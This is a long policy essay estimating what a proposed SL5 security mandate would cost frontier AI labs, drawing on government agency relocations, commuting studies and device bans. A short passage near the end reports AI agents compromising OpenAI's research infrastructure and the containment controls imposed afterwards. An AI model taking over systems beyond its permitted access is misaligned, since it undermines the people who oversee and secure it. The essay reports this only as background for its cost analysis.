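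Researchers might still have to move if the long-distance links proved unsafe. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether such a link can withstand an attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They discuss the consequences only for training runs spread over several data centres, but an office in San Francisco would depend on the same kind of link.

The danger depends on what the lab wants to protect. The speed limit applies at the edge of the enclave, before traffic reaches the long-distance line, so a state that broke the encryption still couldn't copy the weights quickly. But it could read the code, messages and results that passed between the office and the data centre. A lab could perhaps accept this if it cared only about its weights, but not if it wanted to protect its techniques, because its researchers would be sending them over that link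 all day.

A rule on cables could have the same effect. Traffic from a Weight Enclave that leaves a Red Zone must run through hardened or alarmed conduit, even if it is encrypted. This is feasible between neighbouring buildings but hardly feasible over hundreds of miles. The draft's summary mentions such conduit only for nearby connections, so the rule probably isn't meant to forbid long links, but as written it applies to connections of any length.

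Even without long links, most researchers might be able to stay in the Bay Area. A lab may have several enclaves and carry weights between them on encrypted disks. It could train a model in the desert, then fly the weights to a small enclave near San Francisco, where researchers could work on them. The people who look after the largest training runs would have to live near them, and so might anyone whose experiments needed more chips than the small enclave had.

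The government could also make the links safer. The National Security Agency certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the one in the draft, but only government bodies and their contractors can get them. A mandate that gave labs access to these devices would be less likely to force people to move than a standard that a lab adopted alone. Given the doubts expressed in the draft, the remote version is a real possibility for some staff but unlikely for a whole research department.

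### Who would have to work there

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, told AI Frontiers in 2025 that putting a whole organisation in a SCIF was "very, very far from what's actually being suggested". He said most lab work does not require direct read access to the weights of full frontier models. The strictest rules would therefore affect only the small groups who work directly on those models.

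The draft covers far more people if read literally. Every computer with network access to protected information must be in a Red Zone, and that information includes secrets as well as models. Thiergart and colleagues list research and software that could help a rival build comparable models among the assets to protect. They also list the models' inputs and outputs, since a rival can use outputs to train an imitation. An engineer who used the lab's best unreleased model to write ordinary code would be handling its outputs and might have to do so in a Red Zone, so the requirement could cover most of the technical staff.

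Nevo was talking about weights, almost a year before the draft appeared, and his account of them still holds. Few people need direct access to weights, and the draft's enclaves restrict how even those people can work with them. Protecting techniques requires broader restrictions, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, including Nevo, acknowledge. The draft also allows for a narrow mandate, because each lab decides which models need SL5 protection, and the SCIF rules that apply depend on whether the lab is guarding against the theft of weights alone or also of techniques.

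The number of covered staff therefore depends mainly on whether the mandate protects techniques. The table below applies the earlier commuting examples to an imaginary lab with 1,000 researchers, all of whom now come in three days a week. The middle row assumes ten secret techniques with a different 30 people working on each, in line with Aschenbrenner's guess that dozens of people need the details of a given breakthrough. All the losses are upper limits.

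| What the mandate protects | Covered staff | Researcher-days lost a year by giving up home days | Further researcher-days lost if the site is half an hour farther each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 50 | 575 | 1,438 |
| Weights and ten techniques | 300 | 3,450 | 8,625 |
| Everything on the wider network | 1,000 | 11,500 | 28,750 |

The first row's low cost doesn't include separating the 50 from everyone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on it. In a lab with no internal barriers, she messages a colleague and gets the whole recipe. At their highest level, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative office, two people prepare a summary that leaves out the secret parts, a security officer reviews it, and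 someone carries it on a disk to a handover point under a two-person rule.

A question that once took five minutes to answer might now take days, and Dr. Chen might not bother to ask the next one. Thiergart said in her talk that the extreme separation typical of US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI labs. A lab could avoid much of this by putting all its researchers in the same Red Zone, where they could talk freely, but then none of them could work from home. It isn't obvious whether the travel saved by the narrow mandate is worth the conversation that may be lost.

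### Other proposals on place and people

| Proposal | Where protected work happens | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft (2026) | Red Zones, in a city or elsewhere | Anyone with access to the protected network |
| RAND on weights (2024), as Nevo describes it | SCIF-like isolation for the most sensitive parts | Small groups working directly on frontier models |
| RAND on techniques (2026), Level 4 | Secure areas and a few approved offices | Staff with access to protected techniques |
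| RAND on techniques (2026), Level 5 | SCIF-grade sites, possibly with housing | Staff cleared by a single country |
| Nevo's security sprint (2025) | Government-owned data centres | Vetted people needed to run them |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | SCIFs | All research staff |

Level 4 would already end home working on protected techniques, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow remote access at that level only from a small set of approved, fixed offices. A lab that chose Level 4 over Level 5, the highest level, would therefore lose just as many home days. But its staff would not face the possibility of living on site, and access would not be limited to people with one country's clearance.

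In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress think tank, Nevo proposes data centres that the government would own and run in partnership with companies, much like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. They would cost tens of billions of dollars. Only vetted people needed to operate a site could enter it, so it could be a thousand miles from San Francisco without most researchers having to move. Researchers would use the models through controlled software interfaces. Nevo suggests an air-gapped network for those who need the freest access to sensitive material, and they would presumably have to work in a secure room somewhere.

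Aschenbrenner's proposal is the broadest. He wanted all research staff to work in SCIFs, under constant monitoring and with much less freedom to leave their jobs. Elsewhere in the same essay series, he expected a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location, which is close to the middle row of the table for 1,000 researchers. If they refused to go, a lab would lose the researchers it needs most.

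## A distant site: the move of two US research agencies to Kansas City

In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) transferred most of two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City, Missouri, about 950 miles away, and learned how many of their staff would refuse to move. The Economic Research Service (ERS) mostly employs economists, who study subjects such as food prices and farm trade. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) employs scientists and grant specialists, who award about $2 billion a year for research and education.

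The move is a useful comparison for a mandate to work at a distant secure site. The staff were office-based specialists asked to do the same work for the same employer in a new city, so most of those who refused presumably did so because of the location. The best evidence comes from *Agency Relocations* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

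### Four months to decide

USDA announced in August 2018 that the agencies would leave Washington, but it did not choose Kansas City until June 2019. The move took effect on 30 September, which gave staff about four months to decide. Of the agencies' 644 positions, 547 were to move and 97 would stay in Washington.

Published figures for the share of employees who refused to move range from 63% to 85%. The Fence Post's *Fewer than half ERS, NIFA employees plan to move to Kansas City* reported an early USDA count of 145 acceptances and 250 refusals, which included people who didn't reply. After the move, the Congressional Research Service's *Relocation of the USDA Research Agencies* (2020) put refusals at about 75%. Federal News Network's *USDA relocation of food assistance employees will lead to major staffing losses* (2026) gives about 85%. The 75% figure is probably the safest, since it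 dates from after the move and matches USDA's prediction, in its briefing documents, that ERS would lose 65 to 75% of its employees if it left the Washington area. In its economic case for the move, USDA nevertheless assumed that nobody would leave.

GAO gives the number of permanent full-time staff at the end of each September:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERS, all staff | 273 | 210 | 193 | 246 |
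| ERS, economists | 165 | 131 | 129 | 168 |
| NIFA, all staff | 288 | 197 | 183 | 246 |
| Both agencies, staff with more than two years' service there | 465 | 342 | 144 | 134 |

Staffing was lowest in February 2020, when, according to the Congressional Research Service, the agencies had 211 permanent staff between them, about a third of their 644 positions. Hiring then raised the number to 492 by September 2021 and 608 by June 2022, more than the 561 they had in September 2018.

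Experience recovered much less. Only 134 staff in September 2021 had more than two years' service, which means they had joined before the move took effect, so at most 134 of the 561 people employed in September 2018 were still there three years later. Some of the others would have left anyway. About 10% of staff left in the year to September 2018, nearly all of them before the move was announced, and at that rate about 400 of the 561 would have remained. The agencies therefore probably lost around 270 experienced people because of the move, almost half of their 2018 staff, even though some jobs never left Washington.

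### Fewer research reports and late grants

ERS published fewer research reports and journal articles in the two fiscal years ending in September 2020. The first of those years ended on the day the move took effect, so output was already falling while employees were deciding whether to go. Agency officials blamed the decline on the loss of staff. The number of research reports returned to roughly its earlier level the following year.

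ERS still published as many short outlook reports on farm markets as before, because the law requires them. Each takes about four weeks. An AI lab short of people would probably make a similar choice, keeping its next model on schedule and dropping long research projects with uncertain results. The damage might then take a year or more to show.

At NIFA, the median time to process a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235. Its regular grants to universities were delayed longer, with most payments arriving about two months late. By the end of March 2020, NIFA had made no payments on any of that year's 454 regular grants, though in earlier years at least a third of recipients had received money by then. NIFA had lost seven of its eight budget staff. A few departures can cause this much disruption when they all come from one team, and a lab could have the same trouble if it lost most of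 the engineers who keep its training runs going.

The following year NIFA processed competitive grants faster than in any of the previous five years. By these measures both agencies recovered in about two years. But GAO counted reports and timed grants without judging their quality, and in September 2021 most employees were still fairly new.

A secure site might recover more slowly than these agencies did, because it could not hire people to work from home. In March 2020, six months after the move, USDA told staff to telework as much as possible because of the pandemic, so most of the rebuilding took place while few people had to be in a Kansas City office. NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote jobs between August 2021 and May 2022, while its whole staff grew by only 77 between September 2021 and June 2022. Officials said offering remote jobs seemed to attract more candidates.

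### Politics, pay, notice and age

Refusals were probably more common in the Kansas City move than they would be at an AI lab, partly because of politics and the way staff were treated. The acting White House chief of staff called the relocations "a wonderful way to streamline government", so employees had some reason to think the administration wanted them to leave. USDA leaders told managers not to collect employees' views on the move. ERS's score in a ranking of employee engagement and satisfaction fell from 67 to 37 in a year. A lab that wanted to keep its researchers would surely treat them better.

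A lab could also pay far more. Federal agencies have to follow government pay scales, and Congress provided only $6 million for NIFA's move, or about $20,000 for each position due to move. Some of that money went to people who left.

The agencies' short notice is a weaker reason to expect a lab to do better. Four months is very little time to sell a house and find a school, but the SL5 Task Force's six-month target for switching to its standard would give a lab's staff only a little more. They would have longer to prepare only if the lab chose the site well in advance and told them where it was.

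The agencies' staff were probably older than a typical AI research team, since 78% of them were 40 or over in 2018. Older people are more likely to own homes and have children at school, and some can retire instead of moving. Yet the younger staff don't seem to have been more willing to move. In the year to September 2019, the number of employees under 40 fell by 34%, and the number aged 40 or over fell by 26%. New hires and employees turning 40 distort these figures slightly, but the figures are no evidence that a young workforce would easily accept a distant site. Young specialists may be less tied to a place, but they can also change jobs more easily.

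### Grand Junction and Newport

Two other government moves had similar results. In July 2019 the US Interior Department announced that it would move most headquarters jobs at the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, from Washington to Grand Junction, Colorado, and other western offices. According to GAO's *Bureau of Land Management* (2021), 41 of the 176 employees who had to move, or 23%, agreed to, and the other 135 left their positions. The 87% loss given in some accounts is calculated from 328 positions, 134 of which were vacant before the move, according to E&E News' *Black, Asian employees hit hard by Trump’s BLM HQ move*.

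The Bureau gave staff 30 days to say whether they would move and another 90 to report for work. Vacancies at headquarters rose from 121 in July 2019 to 326 in March 2020, then fell to 142 by May 2021. Most of the 13 staff GAO interviewed said that vacancies delayed new guidance, and one said an office was basing decisions on outdated policy. The Bureau filled gaps by borrowing people from its state offices, which left some of those offices short-handed. Hiring restrictions made all of these problems worse. In September 2021 the government announced that the headquarters would return to Washington.

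The British move was much shorter. In 2007 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) moved most of its statistical work from London to Newport in south Wales, about 140 miles away. *ONS "needs to increase London presence" a decade after south Wales move* (Dunton, 2016) reports that about 90% of the agency's 1,000 London staff left. Civil Service World's *Whitehall relocation* reports that only seven senior civil servants followed their jobs to Newport.

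An independent review by Charlie Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, concluded that the loss of expertise had significantly harmed the quality of the office's statistics over the following decade, though not necessarily permanently. BBC News' *Leaving London was bad for UK statistics, review says* reports that the review opposed moving back, because the office would then lose the staff who didn't want to live in London, and recommended a larger presence there instead. Bean's finding was a judgement rather than a measurement, and the move to Newport isn't to blame for everything that has gone wrong since. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Systemic Review of Economic Statistics produced by ONS* traced more recent failures to choices by the organisation's leaders. Still, the ten years of harm far exceeded the two years it took to restore the volume of work in Kansas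 City, which suggests that the number of reports can recover well before their quality does.

USDA now plans a larger move, sending more than half of its 4,600 Washington-area employees to regional offices, which may eventually provide better evidence. *US farm agency staff warn trade, research, aid programs at risk* (Douglas, 2026) describes union surveys in which only 3.8% of staff at one agency said they would go to Kansas City and 81% at another said they would refuse to move. USDA told a court that most of the people it had notified would relocate. Employees called this inflated because staff who don't intend to move lose nothing by saying yes (Heckman, 2026, *USDA employees dispute 'inflated' claim*).

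The unions oppose the move and USDA wants it, so neither figure comes from a neutral source. But early acceptances overstated the final number at Grand Junction. The Wildlife Society's *Report finds BLM did not adequately assess HQ move* cites an earlier GAO count of 90 acceptances, more than twice the final 41. If a lab asked its own staff whether they would move, some of those who agreed would probably change their minds too. The result of the new move may not be known for a long time. In October a judge blocked the transfer of about 2,600 employees (Heckman 2026, *A judge just put USDA’s employee relocation plans on ice*), and USDA was still disputing the scope of the order on 4 December.

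### Would AI researchers go?

Dean Ball objects in AI Frontiers that engineers sent to rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. His objection depends on how easily people can find other good jobs, and USDA's own reasoning supports that connection. Its deputy secretary expected most employees to accept relocation this time, and Federal News Network's *USDA expects fewer employees will refuse relocation* (2025) links the forecast to the trouble laid-off federal workers were having finding jobs. Leading AI researchers can easily find other jobs, so they might refuse even more often than the economists did.

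However, a startup could rarely offer them as much computing power as a frontier lab, or the chance to work on the most capable models. A rival frontier lab could offer both, so Ball's objection matters less if every frontier lab has to follow the same rule, as does the loss of days working from home.

Four other replies are possible, though for most of them there is little direct evidence.

Many lab employees have unvested equity, which is company shares that they receive in instalments over several years and forfeit if they leave before receiving them. Someone halfway through a four-year grant would give up half of it by refusing to move. The civil servants had nothing like this to lose, so the government moves don't show how unvested equity would affect departures. It would probably delay some departures rather than prevent them.

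 A rival can also match what a researcher forfeits, and people who already own valuable shares may be rich enough to quit.

Higher pay would keep some people, but a lab couldn't pay enough to keep everyone. A union president told Douglas that childcare, ageing parents and spouses' jobs were among the reasons people might not relocate. More money can cover childcare or replace a spouse's salary, but it can't bring a parent closer or give a spouse who is a surgeon or lawyer a comparable career in a small town.

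**Teams moving together.** Researchers value their colleagues, so each loses less by moving if the whole team goes, but getting everyone to agree is hard. If each member of a ten-person team has an 80% chance of accepting, and they decide independently, there is only about an 11% chance that the whole team goes. Close colleagues would influence one another, which raises that chance but also makes it more likely that many refuse together. It would help a lab to persuade its most respected researchers first. Newport had very few senior people for others to follow.

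Instead of relocating, staff could keep their homes and travel to the site for part of each month, much as some Anthropic employees already come to the office one week a month. A little evidence supports this. Union officials told USDA that a site nearer Washington, such as Raleigh, North Carolina, would let some employees keep their jobs by making longer or weekend commutes.

If each trip takes one working day and people go every fourth week, travel would take 11.5 days a year per researcher, or 11,500 researcher-days for 1,000 covered staff. The larger problem is that each researcher could do protected work only one week in four. Keeping one protected job filled would therefore take four people, all of whom would know its secrets. Rotation suits people who occasionally need direct access to model weights, but not those who work on secret techniques every day.

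### 1,000 covered staff at three departure rates

The table below estimates the one-off loss if a lab moved 1,000 covered staff to a distant site. For the low rate, we assume that rotation, shares and pay keep nearly everyone. The middle rate, about 40% not moving, is based on the US agriculture secretary's guess that 50 to 70% of Washington staff would move, reported in E&E News' *USDA chief says potentially half of its DC staff may not relocate*. The high rate is the Kansas City figure.

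Replacement takes longer when more people leave, because fewer remain to recruit and train the newcomers. ERS and NIFA officials said a shortage of managers slowed their hiring. The agencies took about two years to refill most of their jobs, so a typical job may have stayed empty for about a year. The high row uses that one-year figure, and the shorter times in the other rows are assumptions. New hires work at half speed at first, and a working year has 230 days.

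| Departure rate | People who leave | Time each job is empty | Time at half speed | Days lost per departure | Researcher-days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 3 months | 6 months | 115 | 11,500 |
| 40% | 400 | 6 months | 12 months | 230 | 92,000 |
| 75% | 750 | 12 months | 12 months | 345 | 258,750 |

The 1,000 researchers work a total of 230,000 days a year. In the middle row, the lab therefore loses 40% of a year's work, and in the high row it loses more than a full year's work, spread over about two years. A permanent move at short notice would probably fall between these two rows. All three government moves lost about 75% or more of the staff required to move. The main reasons to expect a lab to keep more of its staff are shares and pay, and the government moves give no evidence of how much those would help.

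A Bay Area site half an hour farther away would lose at most 28,750 researcher-days a year. A distant site would lose as much research time as nine years at that maximum if the departure rate were high, about three years if it were middling, and less than five months if it were low.

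## Longer commutes: inventors whose employers moved

A site within driving distance avoids most of the resignations that follow a move to another city, but covered staff spend more time commuting every working day. The extra hours are easy to count, but the amount of research lost to them is harder to estimate.

The closest measurement comes from *Commuting and Innovation* (Xiao, Wu and Kim, 2021), which studied American inventors whose employers moved to another office in the same metropolitan area. Every 10 kilometres (about six miles) added to an inventor's commute reduced their patents by 5% a year.

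### How an office move isolates distance

People choose where to live, so comparing inventors who live near work with those who live far away would mislead. Productive inventors earn more and tend to buy houses in the suburbs. Xiao and Wu (2019), in an earlier draft with the same title, found that the estimated effect of distance tripled when they compared each inventor with that inventor's own record before the move.

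An office move changes an inventor's commute without the inventor choosing it. Teradyne, which makes equipment for testing electronics, moved its headquarters from Boston to North Reading, Massachusetts, in 2006. Of the ten Teradyne inventors in the data, five ended up farther from work and five closer. All ten went through the same disruption and got the same new building, so a later difference between the two groups probably comes from the change in distance.

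Xiao and Wu combined patent records with home sales records, which gave them inventors' addresses, and with a commercial database of business premises. Their sample was 3,445 inventors at 1,068 companies between 1997 and 2012, all of whom kept the same home and job when their employer moved. About a third lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the result holds without them.

| Inventors | Patents lost per 10 km of added distance |
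|---|---|
| All | 5% |
| Most productive tenth | About 10% |
| Other nine-tenths | Under 4%, possibly chance |
| Those whose office moved farther away | About 12% |
| Those whose office moved closer | No clear effect |

The 5% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 9%, so the study is much better evidence that distance does some harm than of how much. The row for people who ended up farther away is the most relevant to a mandate, but its estimate is even less certain.

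The loss among top inventors is worrying for a lab that depends on a few exceptional people. The draft reports an even larger loss for top inventors whose office moved farther away, more than a third of their patents per 10 km, but this is hard to believe. Recorded patents fell for everyone after the moves, partly because the patent office had not yet ruled on recent applications, and the people with the most patents could lose the most. In a group whose commutes all got longer, some of that fall would look like an effect of distance. The 10% figure is more reliable because it also includes people whose commutes got shorter.

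Xiao and colleagues also report a 7% fall in patent quality per 10 km, based on how often later patents cite an inventor's work. Adding this to the 5% would be a mistake, because the draft appears to measure an inventor's total citations per year, which fall automatically when there are fewer patents to cite. The average patent may have become only slightly worse, or no worse at all.

### Threats to the inference

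A company might move closer to inventors it expects to do well, which would make shorter commutes appear to raise productivity. Xiao and Wu checked for this by comparing the two groups' patenting in the four years before the move. They found no diverging trend in those years, and the gap opened in the year of the move.

A bigger problem is that the study covers only inventors who owned their homes, didn't move, and stayed with the same company. Anyone who found the new commute unbearable and left is missing, so Xiao and Wu think their estimate understates the average harm. In a wider sample, they found that a longer commute raised the rate of leaving by about one percentage point a year, though this narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual threshold. But the study also excludes renters, who can move closer to a new office fairly cheaply. Many young AI researchers presumably rent,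 so the lasting harm to them could be smaller.

The estimated effect also looks large relative to the added travel time. When commutes are measured in minutes, ten more minutes each way reduced patents by about 7%. Twenty minutes is only 4% of an eight-hour day, so the percentage drop in patents would exceed the drop in working time even if all the extra travel came out of work. Tiredness or the loss of late conversations at the office might explain the difference, but so might chance, since the confidence interval runs from about 1% to 12%.

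Home workers in the Trip.com trial saved a similar amount of travel, and their performance hardly changed. This is compatible with the patent results, because the trial could have missed a 7% change in engineers' output and because home workers also lost time with colleagues. Still, the trial is a reason to doubt that the effect of travel is as large as the patent figures suggest.

### A Chinese campus and the Beijing subway

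*Commute costs and labor supply* (Fu and Viard, 2019) also found that a longer commute reduced research, even though the employer, a Chinese university, provided the transport. The university moved its undergraduate teaching from the city to a suburban campus, which added 1 to 1.5 hours to the round trip. Staff also taught 22 fewer hours a year, a fall of 8.4%.

The size of the fall in research is uncertain. In a draft of the same study, Fu and Viard (2014) estimated that published papers per person fell by 58%, but their estimate of lost teaching, 56 hours, was more than double the final figure. Staff there also had more freedom than most employees to cut their hours.

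*Subway, Collaborative Matching, and Innovation* (Koh, Li and Xu, 2025) examines travel between workplaces. As Beijing's subway expanded from 2000 to 2018, cutting travel time between two places by an hour raised the number of joint patents by 15% to 38%, mainly because highly productive innovators found more partners. If a lab sent covered staff to a regional site and left everyone else in San Francisco, even those who live next to the new site would be an hour from colleagues they used to meet at lunch.

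### Patents and AI research

Patents are a poor measure of what a secure site protects. A patent makes the invention public, so a lab that wants to hide a training technique from a foreign state would not patent it. The inventors in the study also averaged less than one patent a year, while an AI researcher may run several experiments in a week. Computing power limits many of those experiments, and training runs continue while the researcher commutes.

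However, the study's dates make it more relevant. Harvard Magazine's *Commuting's Impact on Creativity* reports that the researchers chose 1997 to 2012 because that period largely predates widespread remote work. Inventors at that time often had to leave their work at the office, much as covered staff would. Wu expects the findings to apply to software developers, though he stresses that they are not an argument for working from home.

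The study is probably right that longer commutes harm creative technical work, and that the best people's work suffers more. Its percentages are too uncertain to apply directly to an AI lab, so hours are a better basis for an estimate.

### 92 more round trips, or 460 more hours

Going from three office days a week to five adds 92 round trips a year, or 92 hours at half an hour each way. If the site is also an hour farther each way, travel takes another two hours on each of 230 office days, or 460 hours a year. Smart Cities Dive reports that the average American driver loses 63 hours a year to congestion, so the extra distance would take more than seven times as long.

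Estimates of how much travel time comes out of work vary widely:

- Fu and Viard cite an earlier study in which an extra 40 km a day reduced work by only 15 minutes a week. If the 40 km took an hour, about 5% of the added travel came out of work.
- At the Chinese university, staff spent 80 to 120 more hours a year travelling and taught 22 fewer hours. That is roughly a fifth to a quarter of the travel, before counting any change in preparation or research.
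- The office-space company IWG and the consultancy Arup found that people spend up to 40% of the commuting time they save on extra work, according to People Matters. IWG profits when companies rent offices near employees' homes, so this figure may be too high.

The share is probably higher for people who already work very long hours. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night has 72 hours a week left for everything else if they work 40 hours, and 42 if they work 70. Ten more hours of travel would take 14% of the remaining time at 40 hours of work and 24% at 70. The person working 70 hours has less family time to give up and would have to cut either work or sleep, and less sleep may well damage the next day's research.

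It is therefore reasonable to assume that half of lab staff's added travel time would come out of work, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. An extra hour each way would then take 230 hours of research a year from each researcher, or almost 29 eight-hour days, and another 230 hours from sleep, family and leisure. At most, if all of the added travel came out of work, the loss would be 57.5 days. For someone who works 12 hours a day, a loss of 230 hours is about 19 working days.

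### San Francisco to Livermore

Livermore is a realistic place for a regional site. It is about 45 miles east of San Francisco and already has a guarded nuclear weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore. The drive from San Francisco takes about an hour without traffic and can take much longer with it. A researcher who now commutes half an hour to a San Francisco office would spend about half an hour more each way without traffic, and an hour more if the drive took 90 minutes.

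The table gives that researcher's added travel in hours per year. It assumes that the mandate requires five days a week on site.

| Office days a week now | Shielded office near the present one | Half an hour farther each way | An hour farther each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 230 | 460 |
| 3 | 92 | 322 | 552 |
| 1¼ (Anthropic's written minimum) | 173 | 403 | 633 |

If the secure site were in the city, a researcher who already comes in every day would have no extra travel, while a colleague who comes in three days a week would have two more trips. If the site were in Livermore and that were an hour farther, the first researcher would have only a sixth less extra travel than the colleague.

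The move to Livermore, nearly 60 km from San Francisco in a straight line, is at or beyond the edge of Xiao and Wu's data. They excluded inventors whose distance changed by more than 57 km, and half of the companies moved 8 km or less. They found no sign that the effect weakened with distance. If the patent results held for this move, a loss of 5% per 10 km would come to almost 30%, and a loss of 7% for every ten minutes would come to about 40% for an added hour.

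The move would shorten some commutes. In the inventor study, companies moved 24 km on average, but the average distance between home and work hardly changed, because nearly as many people ended up closer as farther away. A lab whose researchers chose to live in San Francisco could not expect such an even split, but those in the suburbs east of Oakland might have a shorter trip. Others would move house, and the lab could pay them to, as Facebook did in 2015 when it offered staff more than $10,000 to live closer to its Silicon Valley headquarters.

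Some would change jobs instead. The Economist's *The pros and cons of commuting* (2026) describes a study of Nashville teachers in which each extra five minutes of travel one way raised the chance of transferring to another school in the district by 0.8 to 1 percentage point. If that held over longer distances, an extra half hour each way would add about five or six points. Changing labs is a bigger step than changing schools within a district, but a rival with an office in San Francisco could offer employees their old commute back.

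### Working on the shuttle

Employees who take a company shuttle can usually work for much of the ride. If an employee can work for 40 minutes of each added hour, they recover 307 of the 460 hours. They spend the rest walking to the stop, waiting and settling in.

Under a secure-site mandate, bus passengers could use those 307 hours only for unprotected work, because a bus, like a home, cannot qualify as a Red Zone. They could read published papers, answer ordinary email or write code that reveals nothing secret, but they could not look at the day's results or safely discuss them with colleagues on board.

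The benefit therefore depends on how much unprotected work a researcher has. Someone with half an hour of unprotected work a day could do it on the bus and free that time on site, recovering 115 hours a year instead of 307. Someone who works entirely on protected techniques would recover almost nothing, though the ride may be more restful than driving. At the Chinese university, nearly all staff took a free shuttle, and research output still fell.

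Such a person would save more travel time by working fewer, longer days. Working four days a week at the site instead of five would reduce the added travel from 460 hours to 368. In their draft, Fu and Viard found that university staff responded this way, teaching on fewer days and for longer on each. This would be difficult for someone who works 60 hours a week, because each of the four days would include 15 hours of work and up to three hours on the road. A lab could provide beds near the site for those nights, but the person would then spend more evenings away from home.

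## Device bans and the loss of after-hours access: limits at OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence

Limits on devices and logins would affect staff even if a shielded office were next door to the present one and their commute stayed the same. Labs have already adopted some limits of this kind, so those belong in the baseline.

### Limits already in place

OpenAI began tightening its security in 2024 and sped up the work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. The Financial Times described the changes in July 2025, citing unnamed people close to the company, and SiliconANGLE (2025) and others summarised its report.

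OpenAI employees may now see and discuss only the projects they have permission for, a practice called "tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model, for example, the people working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who had been granted access, according to The Decoder. Fingerprint scanners control entry to the offices, and the company keeps proprietary technology on isolated, offline computers. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* compares the result to a classified government facility. The Decoder describes the offline rule slightly differently, saying that internal systems have no internet access unless someone explicitly approves it.

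A system that cannot reach the internet may still accept a login from a company laptop over the company's own network, but an air-gapped system cannot. OpenAI's attendance rule lets its researchers work from home two days a week, so they can presumably reach much of their work from there. A mandate would add little to OpenAI's fingerprint scanning and project separation, but it would add most of the air gap and probably the whole phone ban, since no reported measure takes phones away from staff.

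Safe Superintelligence, the startup led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, requires job candidates to put their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks phone and Wi-Fi signals, before they enter its offices. Israel Hayom (2025) reported this, citing a Wall Street Journal article that relied on one person's account. It is unclear whether the company's employees, who numbered about 20 at the time, must also give up their phones. Even with the phone rule, many of the Tel Aviv staff work from home, according to CTech.

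In 2026 OpenAI added restrictions for a different reason. It discovered in July that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down a service it used for training and restored it with much tighter controls. On 7 August it also moved all work with its new Astra model into higher-security research environments, because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities.

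OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the computing power researchers used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Use for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. Researchers seem to have switched to models they could still work with easily.

One week of chip use is weak evidence of research progress, and OpenAI designed these controls to contain a model rather than to stop spies. Still, the figures suggest a harm that counting lost hours would miss. Under a mandate, researchers might stay just as busy but avoid the lab's best model because other work would be less trouble.

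### The phone, the laptop, remote checks and the internet

A lab could adopt a device ban or an air gap without the other. Together, the two rules take away four things.

The device ban takes away personal phones during the day. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Mobile Devices*, no mobile device may enter a secure space at this US nuclear weapons laboratory, whether it belongs to the employee, the laboratory or the government. Under such a rule, employees could not use a company phone instead. They would miss messages from a child's school or a partner, though a desk telephone and a receptionist could deal with emergencies. Two extra five-minute trips to a locker each day would take 38 hours a year, or about five working days. Some of that time would come out of breaks, and some people might concentrate better without a phone.

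Either the device ban or the air gap would end the use of a work laptop at home. The ban keeps ordinary wireless laptops out of the secure room, and the air gap prevents laptops elsewhere from connecting to the secure network.

The air gap alone ends remote checks on running jobs. The device rules allow staff to use phones at home, but the protected network can't send messages to those phones or receive commands from them.

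The air gap also cuts off the open internet at researchers' desks. Unlike remote access, internet access is easy to restore in part, because the lab can put ordinary computers in an unprotected room down the corridor. Researchers then have to walk there and either remember the answer, write it down, or wait for the lab to screen a file.

### Evenings, weekends and AI agents

Researchers can do some of their evening work on site instead of at home. Someone who writes code at home from eight to ten could write it at the office, which would be unpleasant, but the lab would lose little work. In the earlier example, a person works 70 hours a week, 20 of them at home. If that person made up 18 of those hours on site, the two lost hours a week would add up to 92 hours a year, or 11.5 eight-hour days.

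A quick check on a job at eleven at night cannot move in the same way, because nobody will drive to a secure site for a five-minute task. Yet without that check, the next eight hours of computing may produce nothing. Short checks could therefore be the largest of the four losses for people who already work in person, even though they take the least time.

Meta's training of OPT-175B, a 2022 language model, shows how often a large run used to need attention. *OPT* (2022), released with a public logbook of the run, reports that hardware failures forced staff to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months. Each time, they paused the run on its 992 chips, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. If the failures were spread evenly through the week, about 25 of the 35 happened outside 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays.

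Some problems also required judgement. When the model's error rate began rising uncontrollably, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of data changes the model. A technician can replace a broken machine at night, but someone who understands the experiment has to make this kind of decision.

Software now handles more of the routine failures. Restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study with 256 chips (both cited in *Leto*, 2026). Although these figures differ widely, both mean that many failures no longer need a person.

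Researchers have also started leaving AI agents to run overnight. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. With an eight-hour workday, that is nearly 25 hours of agent time per person per day, much of it from several agents running at once. These agents often need help. In the six months before the figures came out, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

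OpenAI does not break these interventions down by hour or place, so the number made from home is unknown. But an agent that gets stuck at 9 p.m. loses twelve hours if its user can't log in until 9 a.m.

The tasks are also getting longer. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

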